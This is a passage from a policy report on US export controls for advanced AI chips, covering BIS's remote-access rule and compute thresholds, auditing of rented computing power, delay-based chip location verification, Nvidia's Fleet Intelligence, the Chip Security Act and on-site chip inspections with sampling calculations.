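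### What suppliers and operators must know

Under US export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS expects the supplier to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers and to be able to produce it on request. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes the supplier has knowledge unless the supplier resolves the problem before going ahead.

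This presumption gives the data centre a reason to answer, because it can lose the chips if it does not. It protects less against false answers. A supplier that receives a plausible list of customers has little reason to doubt it, and the customers may have deceived the operator.

The supplier only has to judge what it knows at the time of sale, but the control still applies to the chips afterwards. If a data centre starts serving restricted companies above the threshold after delivery, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, and the owner or operator needs a licence for it. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement. A second-hand buyer has the same licensing duty as the original buyer.

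Data centres that were already serving restricted companies on this scale must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, or "face future export restrictions". Whether they meet this deadline depends partly on how quickly BIS processes their applications. WilmerHale notes that BIS has not identified the prohibition that such a licence would lift. BIS has also not defined the "significant" volume of computing power that brings a data centre under the deadline, although it seems to mean the 12-million threshold.

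The threat of future restrictions may still work well against a data centre that wants to stay in business. BIS can't easily take back chips in Malaysia, but an operator that expects to buy Nvidia's next generation has a lot to lose if BIS blocks the sale. However, an operator that has borrowed heavily to buy its present chips and has one large Chinese tenant may lose even more by evicting that tenant.

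### The exemption for recommender systems

No licence is needed if restricted companies use the computing power only for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products, services or content. The exemption does not cover any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software, and the supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS.

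Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks performed among the details in that report. These details identify the user and the amount of computing power. They are much weaker evidence of what the chips compute, because a customer could rank videos during the day and train a language model on the same chips at night. A verifier would need evidence from inside the data centre to know what the chips were computing.

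Katten also found that the exemption conflicts with the preamble, where BIS states that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence. This would leave the exemption with little effect for those operators. The firm advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

### Licences for five countries

BIS added a separate requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to these countries or transfer them within any of them, regardless of who will use the chips. When it reviews an application, BIS considers the country's own export controls and its cooperation on enforcement. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries to the list.

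A recipient whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States is exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. According to the National Law Review, these identify the parties and their parents, the destination, any further end users, and the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS could compare these reports with what data centres say they have. But suppliers do not have to list serial numbers, so BIS could not tell from the reports whether a chip found in China was one of those sent to Malaysia.

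The exemption covers only the country-based requirement. A US cloud company with a data centre in Singapore still needs a licence before it rents more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies.

BIS also wants governments in the region to help, and it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls on their chip supply. The Vanguard USA reports that in November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use. A verifier could compare those figures with the operators' own records, although the figures would not identify the tenants.

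### How much calculation the threshold allows

By The National Law Review's count, 758 H100s are enough to exceed the threshold:

757 × 15,832 = 11,984,824 TPP

758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656 TPP

The same is true of 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which are more than twice as fast. A training run never reaches the chips' peak speed for long, partly because chips wait for data from one another. If the run achieves 40 per cent of the peak, a common assumption, 758 H100s perform in a year

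758 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 31,536,000 ≈ 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This uses the H100's speed for 16-bit numbers. Training with 8-bit numbers could in principle double the total.

The research institute Epoch AI has estimated that training took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for its largest Llama 3.1 model. The total for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, can be estimated from the developer's technical report. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter (a weight that the model uses at a given step) for each token (a short piece of text) in the training data. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

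| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 758 H100s at 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 years |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4 years |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 53 years |

A Chinese developer could not train a rival to the largest models of 2025 with the computing power that one data centre may rent out without a licence, and the leading training runs of 2026 are probably larger. But the same computing power would be enough to repeat a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's nearly three times a year. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low", which is fair given how many cloud companies will have to apply for licences, but it is less obviously low if the aim is to stop restricted companies from training capable models.

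The threshold also limits speed rather than the total amount of calculation. A customer that rents 757 H100s for a whole year stays below it, while one that rents 7,570 for an hour seems to exceed it, although the first customer can do 876 times as much calculation. BIS presumably chose speed because it is simpler to check, since an auditor who knows how many chips of each type a customer can use does not need to know how heavily the customer used them.

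### One customer or all customers together

It is unclear whether the 12 million TPP threshold applies to the computing power each restricted company receives or to the total they all receive. BIS's summary of the rule refers to computing power supplied to "companies", but the explanation that follows refers to "an entity". Law firms' readings differ in the same way. WilmerHale describes counting the access that "companies" covered by the rule receive. Katten describes access for "a" restricted company and advises operators to track each customer group, meaning a company and its affiliates, against the threshold.

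If a data centre in Thailand rented 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies, each company would get 11.1 million TPP, so a count by customer would never trigger the control. Together, the companies would get 110.8 million TPP, more than nine times the threshold.

Operators are less likely to commit a violation if they assume that all restricted customers are counted together. Counting them together also makes it harder to cheat by splitting one customer into several apparently unrelated companies. But a large provider with many small Chinese customers might then need a licence even if none of them could train a large model. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the way BIS adds up computing power among the main issues for public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

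### Checking customers and auditing compute

A data centre can use company registers and ownership records for its know-your-customer checks, which take place mostly at the start of the contract. Katten recommends contracts that forbid resale and use by restricted companies and give the operator the right to audit, suspend or terminate the service. An audit of the compute sold uses records that accumulate throughout the contract.

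The provider's scheduling system records which account had which chips and for how long. From this, an auditor can estimate how much calculation the customer performed:

number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time = total FLOP

A customer that used 500 H100s for 90 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed would have performed about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An auditor can establish the number of chips and the time fairly reliably from billing records. Utilisation, the percentage of peak speed achieved, is less certain because the provider may not measure how much useful arithmetic the chips did. If utilisation was between 30 and 50 per cent, the total was between 1.2 and 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An auditor who doesn't trust that estimate can assume 100 per cent, which gives an upper limit of 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

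The total shows how much a customer could have computed, but not whether it trained a model or ran an existing one for its users.

An audit can also look for customers missing from the provider's list by comparing the chip-hours recorded for named customers with the total the site could supply. A site with 4,000 chips, for example, has 4,000 × 720 = 2.88 million chip-hours to sell in a 30-day month. If the records of named customers add up to 2 million, then 880,000 chip-hours are unaccounted for, about as much as 1,222 chips would supply by running all month. The chips may have been idle. Electricity bills could help to check this, because busy chips draw far more power than idle ones.

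This comparison works only if the auditor knows how many chips the site has and gets honest records. The operator controls those records and earns money from the tenants, so an auditor working for BIS or the chip supplier would want to check the records against bank payments or network traffic. Smaller sites may also escape attention. According to the National Law Review, BIS told exporters in May 2025 to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, but the 758 H100s that now trigger the rule would need only about 1 megawatt, including the rest of the servers and cooling.

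A customer can defeat this kind of audit by dividing its purchases among providers. If a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of five independent providers, it has 3,500 chips and 55.4 million TPP, well over four times the threshold. Each provider is below the limit and has accurate records, but none can see the other four contracts.

The rule's provision on linked data centres may not help. It applies more clearly to an operator that runs several sites as one system than to a customer that connects sites belonging to different companies. The developer may also have no need to connect the sites, since it could train its main model at one and use the others for experiments or for serving users. If it trained one model across all five, slow connections between them would probably reduce its utilisation.

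Only someone who sees all five contracts can detect this. Providers would have to report large rentals to BIS, or to a body that they all trust, and name each customer's ultimate parent company so that five subsidiaries appear as one group. BIS would also need to limit how much a company may rent in total, because the developer has broken no obvious rule under the present threshold. These reports would contain commercial secrets about who is buying computing power, and cloud companies would probably resist giving them to a foreign government.

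### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a Singapore data-centre company that became a large customer of Nvidia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between the two companies and of suspicions that some of the chips went to China. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that the US government had considered putting Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. These are allegations, and neither article reports an official finding that Megaspeed diverted chips.

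The case shows why an investigator needs to check location, users and ownership separately. If the chips went to China, a count at Megaspeed's sites should find some missing, and Nvidia's location tool might help to find them. If Chinese companies rented the chips in Southeast Asia, every chip would be where it should be, and only customer records would reveal the arrangement. If a Chinese parent company controlled Megaspeed, Nvidia would have needed a licence to sell it the chips wherever they were. Johnson calls Megaspeed a Chinese company despite its Singapore base, so whether Nvidia needed a licence may depend on who controls the registered owners.

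Under the November rule, Nvidia would need a licence for any new sale to Megaspeed in Singapore or Malaysia, unless Megaspeed turned out to have an American parent. Nvidia would also have to ask about Megaspeed's tenants. BIS would have grounds to examine Megaspeed before delivery, but it would still depend on Megaspeed or an outside investigator for evidence about chips Megaspeed already had.

### The dispute over BIS's authority

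BIS's earlier position was that export rules do not cover the supply of computing capacity. It took this position in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. It is unclear whether BIS can now restrict the same service without a new law.

BIS's best argument is that the rule restricts the chips. The regulations already define an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use or end user, even if the item stays in the same place. BIS has long restricted goods based on their intended use, and it can argue that serving a restricted company is another use of a chip.

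WilmerHale doubts that this settles the matter. When a Malaysian operator replaces a Japanese tenant with a Chinese one, the same company still owns and runs the chips, and only the recipient of the service changes. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access. Congress described the bill as an expansion of BIS's authority, which suggests that lawmakers thought the existing law fell short. BIS may still have the power already, since agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they have. The bill had not become law by 18 November 2026, and if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

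Since 2023, BIS regulations have required a licence for advanced chips exported "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. BIS now maintains that this requirement always covered data centres where such a company was the main remote user, with more than 50 per cent of the total compute. This older control depends on the customer's share of the compute, not on the 12-million threshold. At a site with 400 H100s, a Chinese tenant with 240 of them would be far below the new threshold but would still be the main remote user.

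BIS encourages companies that violated the older control to report themselves. The National Law Review mocks the idea that the prohibition had always existed, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier projects "contestable". Even Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), a client summary of the new rule, says the earlier rules arguably left remote access open. In its guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they needed licences for chips meant for companies with Chinese parents, but told genuine data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using chips they already had. An operator could reasonably have taken this to mean that its existing business was lawful.

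BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement between agencies. If a court ruled that BIS could not regulate the renting of computing power, BIS could still refuse chips to a data centre in Malaysia or write limits on its tenants into an export licence. It would have less control over a data centre in Germany, which needs no licence for most of its chips.

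## Checking where a chip is

An export licence may allow a chip in one country but forbid its owner to move it to another. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites an estimate that about 100,000 controlled chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from tens of thousands to a million. BIS is short of money and staff to look for them. Delay-based location verification would be a cheaper way to check where chips are. A trusted server times how long a chip takes to answer a message and calculates the farthest away the chip could be.

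### Timing the reply

The basic scheme comes from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The scheme requires a landmark, which is a server at a known place, and a chip with a secret key in its hardware.

1. The landmark chooses a new random number (the challenge), sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back.
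3. The landmark stops the clock and checks that the signature comes from the right chip.
4. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance.

The number has to be new each time, because otherwise the owner could record a reply and send it again later from a computer near the landmark.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go out and come back. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, then

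distance ≤ (t ÷ 2) × 200 km = t × 100 km.

Suppose a company declares that a chip is in Singapore, and a landmark there gets a reply from the chip after 2 milliseconds. The chip is at most 200 km from the landmark. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km away, and a round trip there would take nearly 20 milliseconds, so the chip is not in China.

A chip that passes the check may still be outside Singapore, because Johor in Malaysia and Batam in Indonesia are both well within 200 km. BIS now generally requires a licence to send advanced chips to either country, so an owner could illegally move the chip to Johor and still pass. A faster reply would narrow the area, but the check also counts the time the chip takes to sign the number as travel time, and each millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the possible distance.

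Congestion and detours can only lengthen the trip, so the landmark repeats the measurement and keeps the shortest time. A later implementation outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests about 20 repetitions.

### Why a distant chip can't pass as a near one

Suppose the chip is really in Shenzhen, 2,600 km from Singapore. The round trip takes at least 26 milliseconds in fibre. If the owner delays the reply until 40 milliseconds have passed, the landmark calculates a maximum distance of 4,000 km. This wider limit doesn't place the chip in Singapore, which would require a reply within a few milliseconds. A relay computer in Singapore would not help the owner, because it would have to fetch the signature from Shenzhen.

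IAPS therefore recommends a time limit on the reply. If the reply takes longer, the verifier can't rule out that the chip is in a forbidden location. A slow reply doesn't prove smuggling, since a chip in a permitted location may have a bad connection.

Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, argues that attackers can add delay but cannot remove it. This is true if the verifier calculates the maximum distance using the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. It is less true if the verifier uses the speed of light in fibre, because radio signals travel faster than that. A perfectly straight radio link could carry a message from Singapore to Shenzhen and back in 17.3 milliseconds. Using the fibre speed, the verifier would calculate a maximum distance of 1,730 km and wrongly conclude that the chip was outside China. Using the vacuum speed, which allows 150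 km per millisecond of round trip, it would get the correct answer of 2,600 km.

Few smugglers could build such a link, but leasing a private fibre line is easier. A private line can be faster than the verifier expects if the verifier calibrated its estimates with ordinary internet traffic, which takes detours and is slower than the physical limit. IAPS estimates that leasing one fibre between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km apart, costs roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month.

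The vacuum limit avoids this problem but makes it harder for honest owners to pass. Based on some experiments with real internet delays, IAPS expects that chips might fail to prove a nearby location more than half the time. It found an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul as Shanghai is. By the fibre formula, 356 milliseconds allows a distance of 35,600 km, farther than any two points on Earth can be, so the verifier can't use this measurement to rule out any location on Earth.

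Some schemes combine measurements from several landmarks to estimate a chip's position instead of setting a maximum distance. An owner can fake a location more easily under these schemes by delaying the replies to some landmarks more than others. IAPS cites experiments in which attackers moved the apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection.

### The key and the servers

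The check also fails if the owner can copy the chip's key. A computer in Singapore with the copy could answer in 2 milliseconds while the chip ran in Shenzhen. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that the key is on the chip itself, according to Nvidia's documents, and that removing it would require highly specialised tools. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that better physical protection of the key would make location checks much more trustworthy than they are with existing chips.

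Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to extract 10,000 keys. A software flaw that exposed the keys would make this much easier. The server's ordinary processor is one possible weak point because it relays the AI chip's messages. It must be able to pass on the chip's signatures but not produce them.

The position of the landmarks matters as much as the security of the key. If the only landmark were in Tokyo, about 5,300 km from Singapore, a round trip to a chip in Singapore would take 53 milliseconds even over a perfect fibre connection. The reply would then show only that the chip was within 5,300 km of Tokyo, an area that includes most of China. A landmark in Singapore solves this. Seoul is harder because it is only about 600 km from the Chinese city of Qingdao, so a reply to a landmark in Seoul has to arrive within 4 milliseconds to rule out Qingdao by the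 vacuum limit.

An attacker can also take over a landmark and report false times. In one study that IAPS cites, attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift an estimated location by about 700 km. Landmarks inside China would be particularly exposed to this. Delay checks are therefore better at showing that a chip in Malaysia has not gone to China than at showing which Chinese building holds a licensed H200.

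Avellar and Grunewald would have chip makers such as Nvidia run these servers. *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends a third party certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET's proposal seems better, because a chip maker may lose a customer by reporting that the customer's chips are in the wrong country.

### Measured accuracy

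Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of location verification has worked on Nvidia's H100. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the demonstration used Google Cloud servers as landmarks. Neither source gives an error in kilometres.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) compared measured round-trip times with a cloud chip's true site and 11 false sites around the world. The times were consistent with the true site and ruled out nine of the false ones. They also revealed that one measuring station was not where its operator had registered it. Because the test timed replies from the rented machine, it shows how well internet delays can separate distant places but provides little evidence about whether a chip's owner could cheat.

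Studies of ordinary internet servers suggest that better precision is possible. The implementation outline cites a European study that had a median error under 100 km using 80 landmarks, and similar precision in the United States using 450. With a median error of 100 km, half the estimates are off by more than that. This precision is good enough to tell Malaysia from China, but probably not Singapore from Johor.

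### Chips that don't answer

A chip can reply to a location check only while it has power and a network connection. Smugglers often divert chips in transit, according to Transformer, and a chip in a crate cannot sign a reply. Once the chip is in China, its new owner can keep it off the landmarks' network. In most cases, then, the verifier would notice that a chip sold to a company in Malaysia had never replied, or had stopped replying, but would not learn that the chip was in Shenzhen.

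To notice this, the verifier needs a register of every chip sold and its intended location. CSET recommends that one body, such as BIS or the chip designer, keep track of each chip even when it changes hands.

A chip can also stop responding for innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips in which the owner replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of faults. At that rate, about 450 chips in a fleet of 100,000 would permanently stop responding each year, and others would not respond because they were in storage or behind a badly configured firewall. Someone would have to investigate all of these, and CSET recommends physical inspections for this purpose.

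### GPS, internet addresses and physical checks

| Method | Evidence | Typical precision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | Time taken by a signed reply | Tens to hundreds of km | No result while the chip is offline |
| GPS | Position calculated from satellite signals | 3 to 100 m | Weak indoors and easy to fake |
| Internet address | Records of where the address is in use | City or country | A relay service can hide the true address |
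| Hidden tracker | Signals from a device in the shipment | Depends on the device | Smugglers can find and remove it |
| Return request | The chip itself, handed in at short notice | Country | Covers only a small sample |

GPS is far more precise than signal delay, but the device calculates its own position and the verifier has to trust the result. IAPS cites researchers who built equipment to fake GPS signals for about $200. Satellite signals also often fail to reach chips inside a data centre. Internet location can be faked too, and one demonstration did so for less than $120. IAPS still thinks these methods may be enough for companies that gain little from cheating and would lose a lot if caught.

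Physical checks don't depend on the chip's software. SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025) relays a Reuters report that US authorities hid tracking devices in shipments they considered likely to be diverted. A tracker can follow a chip in transit, when delay checks are impossible. Avellar and Grunewald also propose asking owners to bring randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. The deadline makes it hard to fetch a chip from another country, and the method would work even if the owner had extracted the key. Site visits provide similar evidence for many chips at once, but they cost more.

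Another approach has neighbouring machines regularly confirm each other's presence. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* quotes a supporter who calls this less intrusive than GPS. The checks would reveal if a smuggler had removed a few machines, but not if the whole group had moved together, because the machines would still detect each other.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

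Nvidia already has a tool that reports chip locations, Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025 mainly to help companies manage data centres. According to NVIDIA (2026), customers install a small program, or agent, on their servers. The agent sends data to an Nvidia cloud service, where customers can see their chips' use, temperature, power consumption and faults. Nvidia has published the agent's code so that customers can inspect it.

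The service also lists the chips and can check their identity and software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the service supports three generations of chips but provides cryptographic proof of identity only for the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For the oldest generation, Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200, a verifier would depend more on data from a server that the customer controls.

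It is not entirely clear who sees the locations. The data go to Nvidia's cloud service, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer.

Customers could at first decline to use the tool, so it did little against smuggling, as Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that gives them preferred access to its chips. On 30 November, three days before its chief executive testified in the Senate, Nvidia announced a broader requirement. Non-US "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) must use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for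 BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. For comparison, BIS approved almost 880,000 chips for China alone in about six months. The covered chips are also likely less worrying than others, because until recently their owners had mostly volunteered to use the tool.

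According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia has not said when the requirement begins or how it will determine the chips' locations for the audits. It has been developing a method based on signal delays, which would provide much stronger evidence than a location that customers enter in a database themselves. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for companies that do not comply. Nvidia's strongest penalty would presumably be to stop selling them chips.

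### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make location checks a legal requirement. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version unanimously in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main duties in the committee's text:

- Within one year, the Commerce Department must require advanced chips going abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether anyone has illegally diverted them.
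- Also within one year, it must write a rule on reporting to BIS when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has not been diverted, or when there is evidence of tampering.
- It must assess stronger mechanisms within two years, and may require them up to two years after that.
- It may keep a record of the location and end user of every exported chip.

The bill does not require signal-delay checks. A mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the customer's site. CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a summary by a group that supports the bill, says audits would suit data centres with no internet connection. Dorsey believes companies will choose the method, while Rehman reads the text as leaving the choice to the Commerce Department. CSET recommends letting companies choose at first and having BIS decide after a test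 period whether to require a particular method.

The reporting duty has broadened since the bill was introduced. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy explains that the first version required exporters to tell BIS if they had "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place. In the committee's version, a failed check can be enough to require a report, after a reasonable time for repairs. If 1 per cent of 100,000 chips still failed after that, BIS would receive reports on 1,000 chips, and most of the failures might be innocent.

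The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, as House and Senate leaders already had, according to unnamed people cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text or passed the defence bill, although it has passed one every year for half a century. If the one-year deadline survives and the bill becomes law in December, the first requirement would be due by December 2027.

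### Objections and replies

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that a tracking mechanism could create a security hole in every chip, including those in American hospitals and military systems. It compares the mechanism to the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read encrypted messages. A researcher found a serious flaw in the chip the following year.

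Supporters reply that a delay check doesn't need access to anything the chip is computing, because the landmark only receives a signature and measures the delay. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that the chip could reveal even less by measuring the distance itself and proving only that it is in an allowed area. The Clipper comparison is weak for this method, because Clipper was designed to expose private data. But new firmware can have bugs, and data centres would have to let outside messages through their firewalls.

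The Center is more concerned about a kill switch, because the original Senate bill asked officials to study ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. This overstates the clause it quotes, which only bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch. A company could apparently still add one voluntarily.

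Industry groups, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, have also objected to the cost and called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, recalls Nvidia staff telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Even so, it is now hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, because Nvidia requires some of its own customers to verify locations.

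IAPS estimates that the firmware would cost less than $1 million and that a network of 100 to 500 landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher figure is about 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's sales to China in one quarter. These estimates exclude the cost of investigating failed checks. CSET calls the overall cost "feasible but non-trivial".

It is harder to tell how foreign buyers would react. Critics fear that buyers would distrust American chips and turn to suppliers such as Huawei. Supporters argue that reliable checks would let BIS approve more exports to countries where it now fears smuggling. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably depends on whether buyers have a good alternative. As long as Nvidia's chips are much better than Huawei's, many buyers may accept tracking they dislike.

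The Chinese government has already objected. In 2025 its cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a weaker chip made for China (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). The regulator cited American experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips have kill switches or backdoors, and Jacobs reports that Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a chip.

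That denial may not reassure Beijing. Customers can read the published code of Nvidia's agent, but that code does not show them all the firmware inside the chip. American proposals also give the Chinese regulator some reason for concern. IAPS suggests that regulators could combine location checks with chips that refuse to run where they are not authorised. A check that only measures distance is much less threatening, but a Chinese buyer would have to trust that a later update would not add other functions.

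### Who is using the chip

A chip that passes the check may still be working for a forbidden user. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which might belong to Google's or Microsoft's cloud or to a Chinese shell company training a model. The chip's reply would take the same 2 milliseconds whoever rented it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes a similar objection and concludes that location means little without context. That goes too far, because a reply that rules out China is valuable evidence against smuggling.

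Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is under investigation over possible chip diversion and denies wrongdoing. In November, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told reporters that his company had studied Megaspeed's deployments of Nvidia chips and "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware. If Huang's count is right, it rebuts the allegation that chips went missing, but it doesn't show who rented them or what they computed.

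## Inspecting sites and counting chips

Inspectors can check chips that are switched off or offline, which signal-delay checks cannot cover. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but the most invasive of their ten methods. Because each visit takes so much staff time, they would reserve inspections for high-risk exports.

### A visit, step by step

Suppose the operator of a data centre in Malaysia says it holds 10,000 H100s. Before the visit, the operator sends the inspectors a declaration listing the chips by serial number, along with a map of the racks, the export licence and the logs of the chips' arrival. The operator also names the staff who will show the inspectors around.

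States already send similar lists of nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) notes that the agency keeps these lists confidential, and expects that AI companies would cooperate more readily if their lists were confidential too. Krawec rates a worldwide version as hard to achieve soon, because no international body has the power to demand the lists. BIS could still demand them from companies that want American chips.

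The inspectors then compare the declaration with sales invoices, carriers' waybills and warehouse receipts. If sellers' records show 10,400 chips going to this operator, it has to explain the 400 missing from its declaration. BIS's own records are a weak basis for this comparison because licence applications and export filings show how many chips a company has received over time, but not how many a site holds today. Data centres with validated status had to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but that status no longer exists.

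Inspectors count the servers at the site. AI servers commonly hold eight chips each, so 10,000 chips would fill 1,250 servers. A count can be useful even when the records are poor. If the building is too small for all the chips the operator bought, some of them must be elsewhere.

Next, the inspectors open a sample of servers, because a label doesn't prove what is inside. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to send servers worth $2.5 billion to China through companies in South-East Asia. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme replaced machines already sent to China with non-working replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

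These are allegations, but they show what an inspector has to guard against. Avellar and Grunewald recommend verifying the identity of the company's representatives, checking the labels for tampering, and testing whether the equipment works. The strongest test is to switch on a chip and have it sign a message with its secret key, which a replica cannot do.

Seals and cameras monitor sites between visits. A seal breaks when someone opens the server, so it reveals tampering but does not prevent it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that verification hardware should also reveal tampering, as the IAEA's does, because tamper-proof hardware is too much to ask for. Seals on working servers would be a nuisance, though, because technicians would break some during ordinary repairs and have to report each one.

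*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes adding security cameras and guarded exits if chips could otherwise be removed between visits. Avellar and Grunewald worry that an operator could replace a live video feed with an AI-generated one. They suggest placing each camera in view of another and storing a cryptographic certificate in each, so the inspector knows which device the footage comes from. An inspector can also direct a staff member around the building by video and ask them to hold up a code or open a particular rack.

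On the return visit, the inspectors check the seals and work out how many chips should be there:

chips at last visit + arrivals − departures = expected chips

10,000 + 1,200 − 150 = 11,050

If inspectors expect 11,050 chips and count 11,000, then 50 are missing. The IAEA accounts for nuclear material in a similar way, but some of that material is powder or liquid, and small measurement errors can hide a small theft. Chips can be counted exactly, so a careful count leaves no such margin. An operator could still borrow chips from another site for the day, so inspectors have good reason to arrive unannounced and record serial numbers at both sites.

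### How many chips to open

Testing all 10,000 chips would disrupt the data centre, so the inspectors choose some at random. The formula for the laboratory's samples of H200s applies here too. If a fraction f of the chips is false, a sample of n finds at least one false chip with a probability of

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the chips are false and the inspectors want a 95 per cent chance of finding one. They need 0.99ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, which gives

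n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1,

so they have to test 299 chips.

| Share of chips that are false | Sample for a 95 per cent chance | Sample for a 99 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 | 44 |
| 5 per cent | 59 | 90 |
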